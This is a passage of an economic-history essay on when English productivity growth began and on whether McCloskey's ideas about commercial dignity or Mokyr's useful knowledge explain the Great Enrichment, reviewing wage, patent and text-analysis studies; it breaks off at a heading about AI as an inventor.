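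Estimates of the working year are least reliable for the years just after the plague. Humphries and Weisdorf (2016), in *Unreal Wages?*, estimate that people then worked as few as 100 days a year, but they also report that employers, backed by the state, held down yearly pay more successfully than daily pay. On the Berkeley estate, auditors refused to allow higher pay for farm servants until the 1360s. Dividing a yearly wage that the law kept low by a daily wage that had risen makes the working year look shorter than it was.

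When Bouscasse and colleagues use these estimates of days worked, productivity growth still begins in 1600 but is somewhat faster, at 3% a decade until 1800 and 6% after 1810. Extra days of work should have pushed daily wages down just as extra people would, and since wages did not fall accordingly, productivity must have risen more. The 3% rate, about 0.3% a year, matches the TFP growth that Broadberry and Zhai calculated from output records for the 1690s to the 1830s. Broadberry and Zhai also counted days worked, though they gave farmland a much smaller weight.

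Humphries and Weisdorf find that labourers' yearly incomes began their long rise in the late sixteenth century, which they attribute mainly to a longer working year. Extra days raise yearly income without raising daily output, so this finding does not confirm that productivity began to grow around 1600. Productivity may still have begun to grow at about the same time as the working year lengthened.

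### Other data and Clark's rival series

The result does not depend much on the choice of wage or population data. Bouscasse and colleagues tried Clark's wages for farm labourers and for skilled building craftsmen, Robert Allen's wage series for the period after 1770, and Humphries and Weisdorf's series of yearly incomes. All gave similar results, with some differences in the earliest centuries. Using Broadberry's population estimates for the period before 1540 also made little difference.

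The medieval population is still the least reliable figure. Bouscasse and colleagues allow for a peak of 4.5 to 6 million people before the Black Death. With a slope of 0.70 and the same wages, the higher figure implies productivity about 22% higher than the lower one does. In another comment on their work, in the Hoover Institution's *Comments on When Did Growth Begin?* (2023), a discussant asked economic historians to "settle the wage question".

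Clark (2010), in *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209–2008*, estimated the economy's productivity from real wages, land rents and interest rates. If the same inputs produce more, somebody must receive the extra output, so a weighted average of these payments should rise with productivity. In Clark's series, the economy was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Allen, by contrast, estimates that productivity in farming alone rose by 162% between 1500 and 1850, and Bouscasse and colleagues put the rise for the whole economy at 95%. Clark wrote that the swings in his series, unless they were errors of measurement, implied "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the pre-industrial economy.

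Some of the difference came from Clark's miscalculation of the growth rate between 1540 and 1550, which produced a false drop of about 22%. *Microbes and Markets* (Clark 2016) corrected this and used new figures for medieval rents. The old rent series falls by 32% between 1250 and 1500 and the new one rises by 45%, a sign of how little historians know about rents in a feudal economy. The corrected efficiency series still rises after the Black Death and falls back when population recovered in the sixteenth century.

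This may be partly right. Real wages rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440, much more than the 62% that a halving of the population would produce. Bouscasse and colleagues also find that productivity fell somewhat between 1450 and 1600, though much less than Clark does. The rest of the gap between the two estimates has several sources, including the smaller weight Clark gives to land. To calculate the weights, Clark had to assume that everyone worked 300 days a year and that 34% of the population worked in every century. Bouscasse and colleagues don't use medieval rents, but most of their estimates rely on the Black Death alone to measure how strongly wages respond to population. When they used all six centuries instead, the results were very similar.

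The two sides' dates for the start of growth are closer than the charts suggest. In *The long march of history*, Clark (2006) used farm wages and population to argue that the economy's efficiency was static from 1250 to 1600. Robinson describes the newer work as largely confirming Clark's view, but places Clark's turning point in the 1630s or 1640s. Three decades of growth at 2% per decade total only about 6%, too little for these records to distinguish a start in 1600 from one in 1630.

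Robinson also calls the rise after 1600 a puzzle. It came too early to be explained by Jethro Tull's and "Turnip" Townshend's improvements in farming, and the climate was unusually cold. Enclosure, the conversion of open fields and commons into private farms, is one possible cause. The fall in farming's share of the workforce from about 1600 is the best independent support for the date, although it doesn't show what farmers were doing better.

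### Why earlier golden ages could last

In the strictest version of Malthus's theory, any gain in wages soon disappears because births rise or deaths fall. That is hard to reconcile with Song China, the Dutch Republic and other societies that prospered for a century or more. Bouscasse and colleagues find that population responded so weakly to income that these long periods of prosperity are consistent with a less strict version of the theory.

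In the baseline estimate, the 161% rise in English real wages after 1270 added only about 3 percentage points a decade to population growth, and the range around that estimate includes no effect. In a version that lets the working year vary, doubling real income adds about 6 points. Even this modest response explains most of England's population growth between 1740 and 1860, because longer working years had raised yearly incomes by much more than daily wages.

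A weak response means that population and wages recover slowly after a plague. They close about 2% of the remaining gap each decade in the baseline and 6% with a variable working year. Half the effect remains after 356 years in the first case and 115 in the second. Earlier studies found 107 and 431 years. The process was therefore slow, but its speed is uncertain. Wages in medieval England also stayed high because disease kept returning and population suffered repeated setbacks until about 1500.

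Steady productivity growth can raise wages for a long time despite this pressure. Wages rise until the extra population growth they cause offsets the gain in productivity, so they rise further when population responds more weakly to them. In the version with a variable working year, where the importance of land before 1760 is 0.49, productivity growth of 3% a decade eventually doubles the real wage, and growth of 6% quadruples it. If productivity then stops growing, wages gradually fall back over several centuries.

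This explains how a golden age could last, but not why every one ended. Dutch income per person fell by about 30% in the forty years after the 1620s. Even with the faster English response, population growth would have undone only about a fifth of the earlier gain in that time, so something else, such as war or lost trade, must have caused most of the decline.

After 1760 the pressure on wages weakened further as land became less important. In the same version of the model, the importance of land falls to 0.22 by 1860, and productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually raise the real wage 18-fold, even if families had never become smaller. In 1860 wages were heading towards a level more than five times what workers earned.

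## McCloskey's case that ideas about commerce caused the enrichment

Records of output, wages and occupations help date the start of growth, but they don't explain much about why people began to invent so much more. Deirdre McCloskey, an economic historian at the Cato Institute, thinks the cause was a change of opinion. She argues that in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, first the Dutch and then the British began to speak of merchants and inventors with respect and to let them work freely, and that many more inventions followed. She made this case in *The Bourgeois Virtues* (2006), *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010) and *Bourgeois Equality* (2016), where "bourgeois" refers to the middle class of traders, managers and inventors.

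McCloskey wants to explain the Great Enrichment, her name for the thirtyfold or greater rise in income per person since 1800. The Industrial Revolution was only the beginning of this rise.

Scholars have debated the thesis in two published exchanges. In 2010, McCloskey debated Gregory Clark, the science writer Matt Ridley and the economist Jonathan Feinstein in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Boudreaux (2014) opened the second exchange by supporting her in *Deirdre McCloskey and Economists' Ideas about Ideas*, and the economic historians Joel Mokyr and John Nye replied with doubts. Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, agrees with her that ideas caused the growth but thinks ideas about science and useful knowledge mattered most.

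### From contempt to respect

McCloskey says that elites despised trade for most of history. In *Bourgeois dignity and liberty* (2009), a draft of her second book, she cites Cicero, who called small-scale commerce vulgar in 44 BC. The Earl of Leicester, whom Elizabeth I sent to the Netherlands in the 1580s, mocked the people he dealt with as "Sovereign Lords Miller and Cheeseman". She dates the change in attitude to about 1600 in Holland and about 1700 in Britain. In the 1660s the Dutch cloth merchant Pieter de la Court compared the freedom to use one's own property to an earthly paradise. In 1691 the English merchant Dudley North wrote that wherever traders thrive, the public thrives too. The word "honest" also changed its meaning, from "noble" in Shakespeare's time to "truthful" in the eighteenth century.

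McCloskey thinks growth needed both liberty and dignity. Liberty meant that law and custom no longer stopped a commoner from starting a business or selling something new, and dignity meant that other people respected those who did. The Jews of Europe between 1800 and 1945 are her example of a group that gained legal liberty without dignity, and so was never safe. She thinks townspeople had always wanted profits and that only their standing changed, whereas Max Weber had argued in 1905 that Protestantism gave people a new psychology.

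McCloskey's favourite case is Richard Arkwright, a tailor's son who made wigs in Bolton and experimented with spinning machines. He died in 1792 as Sir Richard, with one of the largest middle-class fortunes in England. She thinks England in 1560 would have crushed him.

Boudreaux describes the old contempt for commerce as a "dishonor tax" that kept able people out of trade. When the tax declined, more people traded, markets grew, and an inventor could sell to more customers. He also asks how contempt could have held back modern innovators in the Middle Ages, when they hardly existed. He answers that people did scorn inventions that destroyed jobs, and that accepting small ones made larger ones acceptable. McCloskey agrees and adds that the tax applied to every stage of making and selling something new.

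McCloskey doesn't think Europeans were specially suited to respecting commerce. In FEE's *Ideas, Not "Capital," Enriched the World* (2016), she traces the new respect to four accidents: the spread of reading after Gutenberg's press, the Reformation, the Dutch revolt against Spain and the English revolution of the seventeenth century. Each weakened the belief that God had ranked people by birth, and each could have turned out differently.

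### The tests of size and novelty

In much of her second book, McCloskey argues by elimination, rejecting proposed causes that were too small to account for the Great Enrichment or were not new in north-western Europe at the time.

The size test starts from an average income of about $3 a day in 1800, in modern prices. By the 2000s the world average was about $30, and Norway's was $137. McCloskey's estimates of how many times incomes have multiplied in the rich countries vary. She told her critics in 2010 that the multiple was at least 16, while McCloskey (2011), in *Liberty and Dignity Explain the Modern World*, puts it at about 30 before counting improvements in quality, and by 2016 her range was 30 to 100. Over two centuries, a sixteenfold rise needs growth of about 1.4% a year, a thirtyfold rise 1.7% and a hundredfold rise 2.3%, all far above any rate sustained before 1800. Britain's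 gain of about 60% between 1760 and 1850 was small by comparison, so a cause big enough to explain the first cotton mills could still be much too small to explain the whole enrichment.

Saving and investment fail both tests. Medieval peasants saved a large part of each harvest for seed, as McCloskey pointed out in a July 2026 conversation with the writer Yascha Mounk, and the Romans and Chinese invested hugely in roads and canals. Each extra machine also adds less than the one before. In Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates for 1860, 1% more capital raised output by 0.35%. At that rate, capital per worker would have to grow more than 16,000-fold to raise income thirtyfold with no improvement in technology. This is her strongest case. Capital did grow, but she thinks it grew because inventions had made investment profitable. She also rejects schooling as the cause because extra degrees bring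 diminishing returns, though she gives no figure.

Trade was large in the Indian Ocean and the Ottoman Mediterranean for centuries without setting off an industrial revolution. McCloskey also thinks the gains from trade, which come from moving goods and workers to better uses, are too small to explain the sixteenfold enrichment.

Slavery was common in the Middle East, which did not industrialize. McCloskey calls Britain's gains from better property rights after 1688 "small" and its profits from the slave trade "smaller". Theft mostly moves income between people, and she thinks such transfers cannot make whole societies rich. As a modern comparison, McCloskey (2016) writes in *How the Light Really Gets In* that giving billionaires' fortunes to the world's poor would help by one or two per cent, for one year.

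Coal was in everyday use in China, where potters fired porcelain with it. Swedish ironmasters used charcoal instead, and their last charcoal furnace closed in 1965. English law protected property rights some 600 years before the Great Enrichment, and Chinese law protected them too. This persuaded Boudreaux, who had believed for years that secure property began with the Glorious Revolution of 1688, despite having read histories that traced it to the Middle Ages.

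The novelty test is weaker than it looks, because something old can become new in scale or quality. England and Wales went from burning some coal around 1600 to running almost entirely on it by the 1850s, and Chinese kilns don't show that China made a similar shift. Ridley objected that China's coal lay too far from its customers to compete with wood. He also argued that war and slave raiding in the sixteenth-century Mediterranean destroyed what trade had earned, so the Ottoman case is a poor test of what trade can do in peace. Mokyr made a similar point about property. It existed in 1200, but England had become much less violent by 1700, and he doubted that a medieval owner was as secure as one in 1700.

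### Causes that add up

McCloskey accepts that growth needed capital and the rule of law. She compares them to the oxygen in the Chicago fire of 1871, which the fire needed but which doesn't explain why Chicago burned that week. This is a good reply to anyone who offers a single, ever-present condition as the whole explanation, but it doesn't address the possibility that several changes had to combine. If five changes each doubled income and their effects multiplied, together they would raise income 32-fold, yet each one alone would fail her test of size. Similarly, each condition could be too old to pass her test of novelty even if the combination was new.

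By the end of the 2014 debate, McCloskey had reduced her view to a formula in which good institutions and good ideas together produce growth. If so, a country that fails to grow may lack either one, and medieval England's stagnation is no evidence that property rights were unimportant. Nye had already asked why, if early property rights without growth count against institutions, a bourgeois but unindustrialized Netherlands doesn't count against values. McCloskey answered that the Dutch had not really failed, which does not refute his logical point. Earlier in the exchange she had said she was looking for conditions that were necessary or sufficient in a particular place and time, not universal ones. That position is reasonable, but it removes much of the force of her argument by elimination, which used Chinese coal and Ottoman trade as evidence about Britain.

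McCloskey still ranks ideas above institutions, because she thinks institutions work only when people believe in them. She cites an experiment in India that used time clocks to stop nurses from skipping work, which the nurses and their bosses conspired to defeat. Mokyr answered with Korea, where income per person is 18 times higher in the South than in the North, though the two populations shared one culture until recently. That gap exceeds the minimum factor of 16 that McCloskey requires a cause to explain. It is strong evidence that bad government can keep a country poor, but weaker evidence about how enrichment began, because South Korea could borrow technology that others had already invented.

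Another problem with the size test is that growth compounds. A thirtyfold rise over two centuries means growth of about 1.7% a year, against about 0.2% in England before 1700. An explanation therefore has to account for an extra 1.5 percentage points a year, and for why they lasted. A cause that added a quarter of a point a year would be hard to notice in one generation, but over two centuries it would raise income by about 65%. A small event could also start a self-reinforcing process, as when one invention makes the next one easier.

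McCloskey responds to the argument that a small trigger could have set off the enrichment by saying that the trigger was a change in how people talked about commerce, because trade and investment were too old to have set it off. But if a small trigger is enough, rival causes don't have to be large either, and McCloskey can rule them out only by showing that they weren't new.

Ridley used the distinction between what starts growth and what sustains it to defend coal. He argued that earlier booms, such as those in Holland, Italy, China and ancient Greece, began with trade and innovation and then died, but that Britain's continued because coal became cheaper as people mined more of it, while wood and water power ran short. Clark replied that textile inventions, which brought most of the early growth, could have run on water power, and that Amsterdam could buy coal from north-east England as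 easily as London could. Ridley then conceded that coal had done little to start the Industrial Revolution, but not that the revolution could have continued without coal. McCloskey's objections to coal mostly concern how the Industrial Revolution started.

Nobody in either debate quantified the effect of dignity. Nye reminded McCloskey that she used to demand that every economist who proposed a cause answer the question "How big is big?" McCloskey suggested looking for price gaps too wide for transport costs to explain. If contempt works like a tax, places that despise trade should have such gaps, because people there leave profitable opportunities unused. She did not measure the gaps in the debate, and until somebody does, her preferred cause remains untested by the standard she applies to its rivals. Later researchers have tried a different measure, counting the language of progress in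 printed books.

### Whether respect came before success

People may come to admire merchants because merchants have made the country rich. Ridley thinks that tolerance and bourgeois virtues are as much products of an innovative society as causes of one, and he doubts that people have ever really admired innovators. He quotes the economist William Petty, who complained in 1679 that "every man objects" when somebody proposes a new invention.

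Several of the sources McCloskey cites date from after growth had begun. De la Court praised Dutch liberty in the 1660s, when Holland's long growth had already given way to decline, and North wrote after half a century of growth in Britain. Both men were merchants, or close to it, so their words are poor evidence of what everybody else thought. Inventors won public honour even later, in the early nineteenth century according to the historian Christine MacLeod, whom McCloskey cites. *The Times* called them "the elect of the human race" in 1826, and by 1834 a huge statue of James Watt, who had patented his separate condenser in 1769, stood in Westminster Abbey. In the 1830s judges and juries also began to side more often with patent holders.

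McCloskey grants that economic success helped change how people talked about commerce. Dutch wealth irritated the English into imitation, and London was already unusually large when the Stuart kings arrived in 1603. But she insists that between 1600 and 1800 the influence ran mainly from ideas to economic success. Her better evidence is about behaviour. British courts stopped enforcing guild rules in the eighteenth century, and patent applicants began to boast that their machines saved labour, where earlier applicants had promised to create jobs. Applicants presumably wrote what they expected officials to like, so the petitions suggest that opinion had changed beyond the merchants themselves.

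McCloskey's thesis still fits the faster growth after 1800 better than the slower growth of the two centuries before. English productivity began to rise and workers began to leave farming around 1600, but in 1621 the scholar Robert Burton described the market as "a shop of knavery", which McCloskey quotes as typical of its time. She could fairly reply that this early productivity growth, at 2% a decade, was too slow to count as the Great Enrichment.

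Clark pointed to an even longer delay. People had farmed and traded for some 10,000 years, and tax lists from the 1370s show Suffolk villages full of traders and craftsmen. He asked why respect for commerce, if it was merely a fashion, had not caught on earlier, and why it should last. He prefers an evolutionary explanation, in which people slowly became more patient, harder-working and less violent over centuries. McCloskey answers that liberal ideas won only once, by accident, and that people who have tasted liberty rarely give it up. Her answer is consistent, since an accident needs no deep cause, but it is hard to check against a single case. In 2014 she admitted she worried that historians might yet find that China or South Asia had long periods of equally open debate without any enrichment.

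### The Dutch and the Chinese

The Netherlands is the hardest case for the thesis because the Dutch respected merchants before the British did, yet Britain industrialized first. The Dutch also invented the telescope and the microscope and ran a rich trading economy for generations. But Nye describes them after 1800 as relying largely on technology others had created.

One of McCloskey's two replies is that the merchant families who governed Dutch cities became a new aristocracy in the eighteenth century, which reduced respect for ordinary enterprise. Nye asked how anyone could tell when a hierarchy had become harmful enough to stop growth. He also questioned whether the Dutch were less liberal than China under Deng Xiaoping, where merely tolerating business was enough for rapid growth.

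Her other reply is that the Dutch did not fail. They specialised in banking and trade, as London and southern England did, and nobody says that London failed. This is a fair defence of Dutch prosperity, but it implies that respect for merchants did not decide where the factories went. In Britain the industrial towns grew fastest near shallow coal. McCloskey says that opinion in the industrial north also matched her theory, citing the free-trade movement known as the "Manchester School". But that movement dates from the 1830s and 1840s, when Manchester had been spinning cotton by machine for decades.

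China is the reverse case, since it grew fast under a government that never became liberal. In 2010 Clark cited widespread plagiarism and fraud there as proof that growth doesn't need bourgeois virtue. McCloskey answered that cheating had also been rampant in England in the early 1600s, and that China, at $13 a day against $130 in the United States, was far from rich. Nye also cited a survey in which the Chinese supported free markets the most and the French were among those who supported them least, though France was much richer and freer. McCloskey thinks what people tell pollsters matters less than what those in power allow.

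By July 2026 McCloskey was describing China as a partial example of her theory. The Communist Party declared that making money was glorious, let people open shops and factories, and adopted inventions from free societies. When Mounk asked about China's lead in fields such as electric cars, she said that innovation can thrive wherever researchers can discuss technology freely, even if they can't discuss politics. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any successful industry could count as a pocket of freedom. She also made a riskier forecast, that Xi Jinping will probably stop China's income from rising much above its present level, roughly the world average.

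### Her recent statements, and what to expect of a new technology

McCloskey now calls the decisive idea "equality of permission", meaning that everyone may try to better themselves without asking a superior. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Liberalism and the Great Enrichment* (2025), she credits it with raising the world's average income from $2 to $50 a day. She expects India to become the next great creative economy and thinks Europe's trillion-dollar spending plans repeat the mistake of relying on investment from above.

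Her dates have changed along with her wording. In *Equality of Permission*, McCloskey (2024) places the first statement of liberalism two and a half centuries ago, above all in Scotland and Massachusetts, and in 2026 she stressed the late eighteenth century. These dates are closer to the enrichment after 1800. They also leave other causes to explain more of Britain's earlier growth and all of Holland's, although she still says the change began in Holland.

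McCloskey discusses AI briefly in "AI Is Nothing New," an essay in *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (2024), by Brin, Hanson, Godwin and others. She argues that phrase books, bows and writing are all devices that store human intelligence, so people should calm down about AI and be wary of regulating it. The essay contains no estimate of AI's effect on growth, and its examples don't help to make one. Writing and phrase books did not raise incomes thirtyfold, and according to her theory, no device could have done so without a change in how people regarded those who used it.

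McCloskey's theory implies that the gains from a new technology depend mostly on who may experiment with it. If two countries buy the same machines, the one that lets a driver or a shopkeeper build a business on them should gain more than the one that protects existing firms from that competition. In 2014 she scorned American regulators who had opposed Uber and Airbnb. The theory also implies that spending on equipment alone should bring diminishing returns, and that poorer countries should be able to catch up by copying. Some people will lose their livelihoods, and she thinks societies should accept this, perhaps with a safety net, because the winners have far outnumbered the losers since 1800.

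One of McCloskey's own examples shows how hard it is to test the prediction about regulation. In 1917 Norway had a law, which Norwegians called the "braking law", meant to give new factory towns time to settle down. McCloskey cites it as typical hostility to progress, yet Norway is also her leading example of enrichment, with income 45 times its level in 1800. Oil accounts for part of that increase, but the law evidently did not prevent it.

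McCloskey's theory also leaves out machines that might produce ideas themselves, since it explains growth by the number of people who are free to try out ideas. If AI did produce ideas, a country could in principle get more inventions without giving its people any more liberty or respect, though someone would still have to permit the use of those inventions. Comparing countries with similar access to AI would be a fairer test of the theory than arguing from phrase books. The theory would gain support if the countries' growth differed according to how freely people could start businesses with AI, and lose support if the differences followed electricity supply, computing equipment or schooling instead.

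## Books, craft skills and science as evidence for the role of knowledge

People who are free to try out ideas still need ideas that work, and Joel Mokyr looks for the source of those ideas among scientists, instrument makers and mechanics. His theory is easier to check than McCloskey's because knowledge left traces in books, patents, subscription lists and apprenticeship records.

### Mokyr's two kinds of knowledge

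Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds, as Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* explains. Propositional knowledge is about how nature behaves and why, such as the fact that air has weight and presses on everything. Prescriptive knowledge is about how to do something, such as build a pump.

Steam power shows how science and practical skill can advance each other. In the 1640s and 1650s, natural philosophers showed that air exerts pressure. Newcomen's engine of 1712 used that pressure to push a piston down when cold water condensed the steam beneath it. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work any engine could get out of a given amount of heat. His answer helped to found thermodynamics, which later engineers used to design better engines.

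For most of history, people had recipes that worked but couldn't explain why. An ironmaster with such a recipe can improve it by trial and error, but he can't tell which changes are hopeless, and the gains shrink once he has tried the obvious ones. Someone who knows why the recipe works can predict what else will work. The Nobel Prize organisation's *Joel Mokyr* (2025) credits Mokyr with showing that innovations keep following one another only when people can explain them scientifically. His theory is mainly about why growth lasted. Hanlon (2022), in *The Rise of the Engineer*, quotes Mokyr as saying that the true miracle of the Industrial Revolution is that it "did not peter out like so many earlier waves of innovation".

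The theory also has a social side. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025), which awarded Mokyr half of that year's economics prize, explains that scientists in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries began to insist on precise measurement, controlled experiments and reproducible results. Scholars exchanged findings in a Europe-wide network known as the Republic of Letters. Its main rule, according to a former student of Mokyr's in Knowledge Problem's *Ideas, Progress, and Economic Growth*, was that scholars shared their findings and earned a reputation in return. No single ruler could shut the network down, because Europe had many rulers. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633, he published his next major book in the Dutch city of Leiden.

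This network covered much of Europe, so it can't explain why Britain industrialized first. Mokyr (2021) attributes Britain's lead to its craftsmen, arguing that British apprenticeship produced more competent workers, who could build what others designed. France had gifted inventors. Jacques de Vaucanson made a lathe with a sliding tool rest around 1750, some forty years before the better-known British and American versions, but nobody in France developed it further.

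### Counting the language of progress

Mokyr's evidence comes mostly from leading thinkers, who may not have been typical. In *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026) looked for the same beliefs in 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900.

In a January 2024 draft, Almelhem and colleagues analysed 173,031 works from HathiTrust, a digital library of scanned books. They counted how often each word appeared in each book, ignoring word order. A statistical program then sorted the words into 60 topics, groups of words that tend to appear in the same books. One topic includes "water", "iron", "engine", "pressure" and "steam". The researchers took the sets of topics that most often occurred together and labelled them science, religion and political economy, which here covers law, government and trade. They gave each book a share of each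 category, so a manual on mining costs might be 50% science, 45% political economy and 5% religion.

To score belief in progress, they counted how often each book used "progress", "advance", "improvement", "rise", "stride", "amelioration", "betterment" and their variants. A book of 50,000 words that uses them 50 times scores 0.1%. They excluded words not yet used in English in 1643, the year of Newton's birth, such as "development". A third score measures how industrial a book is, based on how often it uses terms from the indexes of a five-volume Victorian handbook of machinery. Terms that appear most often in the indexes, such as "crane", "rope" and "coal", get more weight.

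The published article finds that the languages of science and religion began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century. It also finds that books mixing science with political economy used more of the language of progress during the Enlightenment. Books full of industrial terms did so from the eighteenth century, especially when they also mixed science with political economy. In the draft, works of pure science were neutral about progress or slightly negative. This fits Mokyr's view that the decisive change was the application of science to practical problems. Martin Clare's 1735 book on the motion of fluids, for example, covers siphons, pumps and engines and recommends its subject as useful to mankind.

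Some of the measured change may come from changes in English. In the draft, one of the three topics that define religion consists of "hath", "fame", "religion", "men", "shew", "virtue" and "likewise". Several of those words are merely old-fashioned, so a scientific book could look less religious in 1850 than in 1700 partly because its author no longer wrote "hath". This may also be why Newton's *Principia* scored as the most religious of twelve famous books, ahead of four well-known works of religion, though Almelhem and colleagues attribute its score to Newton's faith.

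The progress words also have everyday meanings. Prices rise, lenders advance money, and landlords pay for improvements to their fields. A book about trade or machinery could use these words without any belief in human progress, and a count that ignores word order doesn't separate these uses. Almelhem and colleagues checked whether they had merely picked up a more cheerful tone by counting words such as "hopeful" and "merry". Books that mixed science with political economy scored lower on these than almost any other books. This rules out general optimism as the explanation, but not the everyday uses of the progress words.

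### Why the date matters

Almelhem and colleagues changed the dates of two shifts between versions of their paper. In the December 2023 abstract, they wrote that industrial works became more progress-oriented from the seventeenth century. The January 2024 abstract repeated this, although the body of the same draft placed the change in the eighteenth century. The published abstract dates it to the eighteenth century and also moves the separation of science and religion from the seventeenth century to the mid-eighteenth. The larger sample probably does not explain the new industrial date, since the smaller one already pointed to the eighteenth century.

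The later date weakens the claim that belief in progress started Britain's growth. English productivity began to rise around 1600, when workers also began to leave farming, so a change in eighteenth-century books can't have caused either. The books also changed only shortly before the factories appeared. In the draft, industrial books that mixed science with political economy became the most progress-oriented in the mid-eighteenth century, a decade or two before the spinning jenny. Some of their authors may simply have been describing improvements they could see.

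Mokyr's explanation of why growth lasted is less affected. Output per hour did not grow by 1% a year until after 1830, and by then writers on industry had been using the language of progress for several generations.

Almelhem and colleagues say that their regressions don't establish causation, because something else may have changed both the language and the economy, or the economy may have changed the language. Rising incomes, for example, could have produced both more inventors and more buyers for books about improvement. Printed words are also weak evidence of what readers did with them. Comparisons between countries would help. As Knowledge Problem reports, the journalist John Burn-Murdoch compared English and Spanish texts in 2024 and found that in both languages the vocabulary of progress changed before national income did. Dutch books would be a harder test, because if they were full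 of the language of progress a century before English ones, belief in progress was not enough to produce factories.

### Mechanics in the English counties

In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) tested the theory's claim about craftsmen by comparing England's counties. They found that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high. Literacy, banks and closeness to coal explained little.

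A 2020 working paper by Kelly and colleagues compares 41 counties, mainly by the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831. No census recorded skills in the eighteenth century, so they used the 1851 census to count elderly mechanics and toolmakers by county of birth, reasoning that these men had learned their trades around the 1790s. Together with wages in the 1760s and access to markets, this measure explains about 70% of the variation in textile employment. A county with 10% more mechanics had about 21% more of its men in textiles, and a county with 10% higher wages had about 44% fewer. Gloucestershire led the woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics. By 1851 West Yorkshire, which had many, had taken its place.

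The measure of skill, based on men aged 60 to 69 in 1851, comes late for a study of origins. These men turned 14 between about 1796 and 1805, a generation after Arkwright patented the water frame, so some of them may have become mechanics because there was already a cotton mill nearby. Counts of watchmakers, locksmiths and gunsmiths, whose trades were older than the mills, had little explanatory power. Kelly and colleagues reply that such men quickly adapted to building machines, and that the people they trained appear in the census under new job titles. That is plausible, since the Manchester cotton spinner John Kennedy recalled that Arkwright's machinery created a demand for watchmakers and instrument makers. But it means that the count of mechanics includes jobs the factories had created.

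To get around this, they looked for something that predicts skill but predates most of the mills, and chose the fee for becoming an apprentice watchmaker between 1750 and 1780. Fees should have been low where many masters competed for apprentices. Using only the variation in skill that fees predict, they estimated that a 1% increase in skill went with a 3.2% increase in textile employment, with a margin of error from about 1% to more than 5%. The simple comparison gave 2.1%.

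*The Last Crusade*, a critique on the Progress Forum, questions this remedy. Growing trade, such as near the port of Liverpool, could have both increased the number of masters in a county and brought in the cotton industry. Fees would then have the same bias as the head count. The critique also objects that the estimate rose, when removing the effect of mills on skills should have lowered it. This objection matters less, because an estimate this imprecise could have moved in either direction by chance.

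The county result applies to textiles. Skill did not predict where people made shoes, clothes, food or wooden goods. Kelly and colleagues expected this because these trades had little new technology. Skill also did not predict the location of metalworking, which grew near coal, in West Midlands districts where people had worked metal since at least the sixteenth century.

It also doesn't involve science, as the critique points out. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2022), in *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions*, try to link science to industry through practical mathematics. Navigators and surveyors needed accurate instruments, and their makers learned some mathematics and very precise metalwork.

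### Readers of the Encyclopédie

Many economists concluded that education mattered little to early industry, because Britain did not lead in schooling and Scandinavia was fully literate by 1800 but still poor. In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014) suspected that these economists had measured the wrong people. In their view, the people who mattered were a small group who followed science and could judge a new machine.

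They identified that group in France from a publisher's list of more than 8,000 subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, an Enlightenment collection of scientific and technical knowledge. The list gave the number of subscribers per head in almost 200 cities. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster between 1750 and 1850, and the link was stronger than before 1750. Soldiers from areas with many subscribers were significantly taller after 1820, a sign of better living standards, but not before 1750. Places with higher literacy were richer but did not grow faster.

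Squicciarini and Voigtländer used British patents to separate innovative industries from old ones in a survey of more than 14,000 French firms from 1839 to 1847. Firms in the innovative industries were much more productive where there had been many subscribers to the Encyclopédie, but firms in the old industries were not. General prosperity should have helped both, so this difference is better evidence for the role of knowledge than city growth alone.

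Subscribers to the *Encyclopédie* were often rich, so money could explain why their cities grew. Squicciarini and Voigtländer found that cities with many noble families grew faster only if they also had many subscribers. Total book sales did not predict growth. They don't think the *Encyclopédie* caused the growth, since the same places had scientific societies and Protestant communities long before. They also don't claim that knowledge was the root cause, because local culture or geography could have produced both the readers and the growth.

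The French and English comparisons can't show why one country overtook another. France had its knowledge elite and still industrialized after Britain. A comparison between English counties can't detect the effect of an advantage they all shared, such as a law or a national market. Local gains also don't simply add up to a national gain, because work can move from one place to another. Some of West Yorkshire's new textile work came from places like Gloucestershire, so a skill that determined where mills were built may have had a smaller effect on how many mills England had.

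### Engineers as professional inventors

Hanlon's patent records cover the whole country over time, so they bear more directly on why growth continued. He linked 11,243 British patents from 1700 to 1849 to 8,328 inventors and recorded the occupation each man gave. Engineers accounted for almost no patents before 1760, about 10% in 1800–10, 20% in the 1840s and just under 30% in the 1860s. Earlier, most mechanical inventions came from manufacturers who improved the machines in their own trade.

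Engineers patented more inventions per person than any other group, worked with partners more often, and patented in a wider range of technologies. Their patents were also of higher quality. In French patents from 1791 to 1843, Hanlon found no similar rise, and many of the engineers who did patent in France were British.

Inventors who began calling themselves engineers might have changed only their label. Patent records list Joseph Bramah, later famous for his locks and hydraulic press, as a cabinet maker in 1778, an engine maker in 1785 and an engineer in 1795. Hanlon therefore followed individual inventors and found that they became more productive once they called themselves engineers. This suggests that the title reflected a real change, though a man might also have adopted it because his inventions had begun to succeed. Civil engineering provides evidence that doesn't depend on titles.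 Parliament put Charles Labelye in charge of building Westminster Bridge, though he had never run a major project. After 1750, experienced engineers with established firms increasingly took charge of such work and trained their successors.

Hanlon explains the effect on growth with a model based on Paul Romer's 1990 work, in which growth depends on how many people look for new ideas and how productive they are. If inventors add 1% a year to the stock of useful ideas and specialization makes them twice as productive, the stock then grows by 2% a year, so a single change in how people invent raises growth permanently. This result depends on a larger stock of ideas making new ones proportionally easier to find. If ideas become harder to find, growth speeds up and then slows again.

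The timing is consistent with engineers helping to sustain growth. They were too rare in the 1760s to account for the first spinning machines, but their share of patents doubled between 1800–10 and the 1840s, when output per hour also grew faster. A faster-growing economy would have employed more engineers in any case, so we can't tell from these two trends how much of the growth engineers caused.

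### AI as a new kind of inventor

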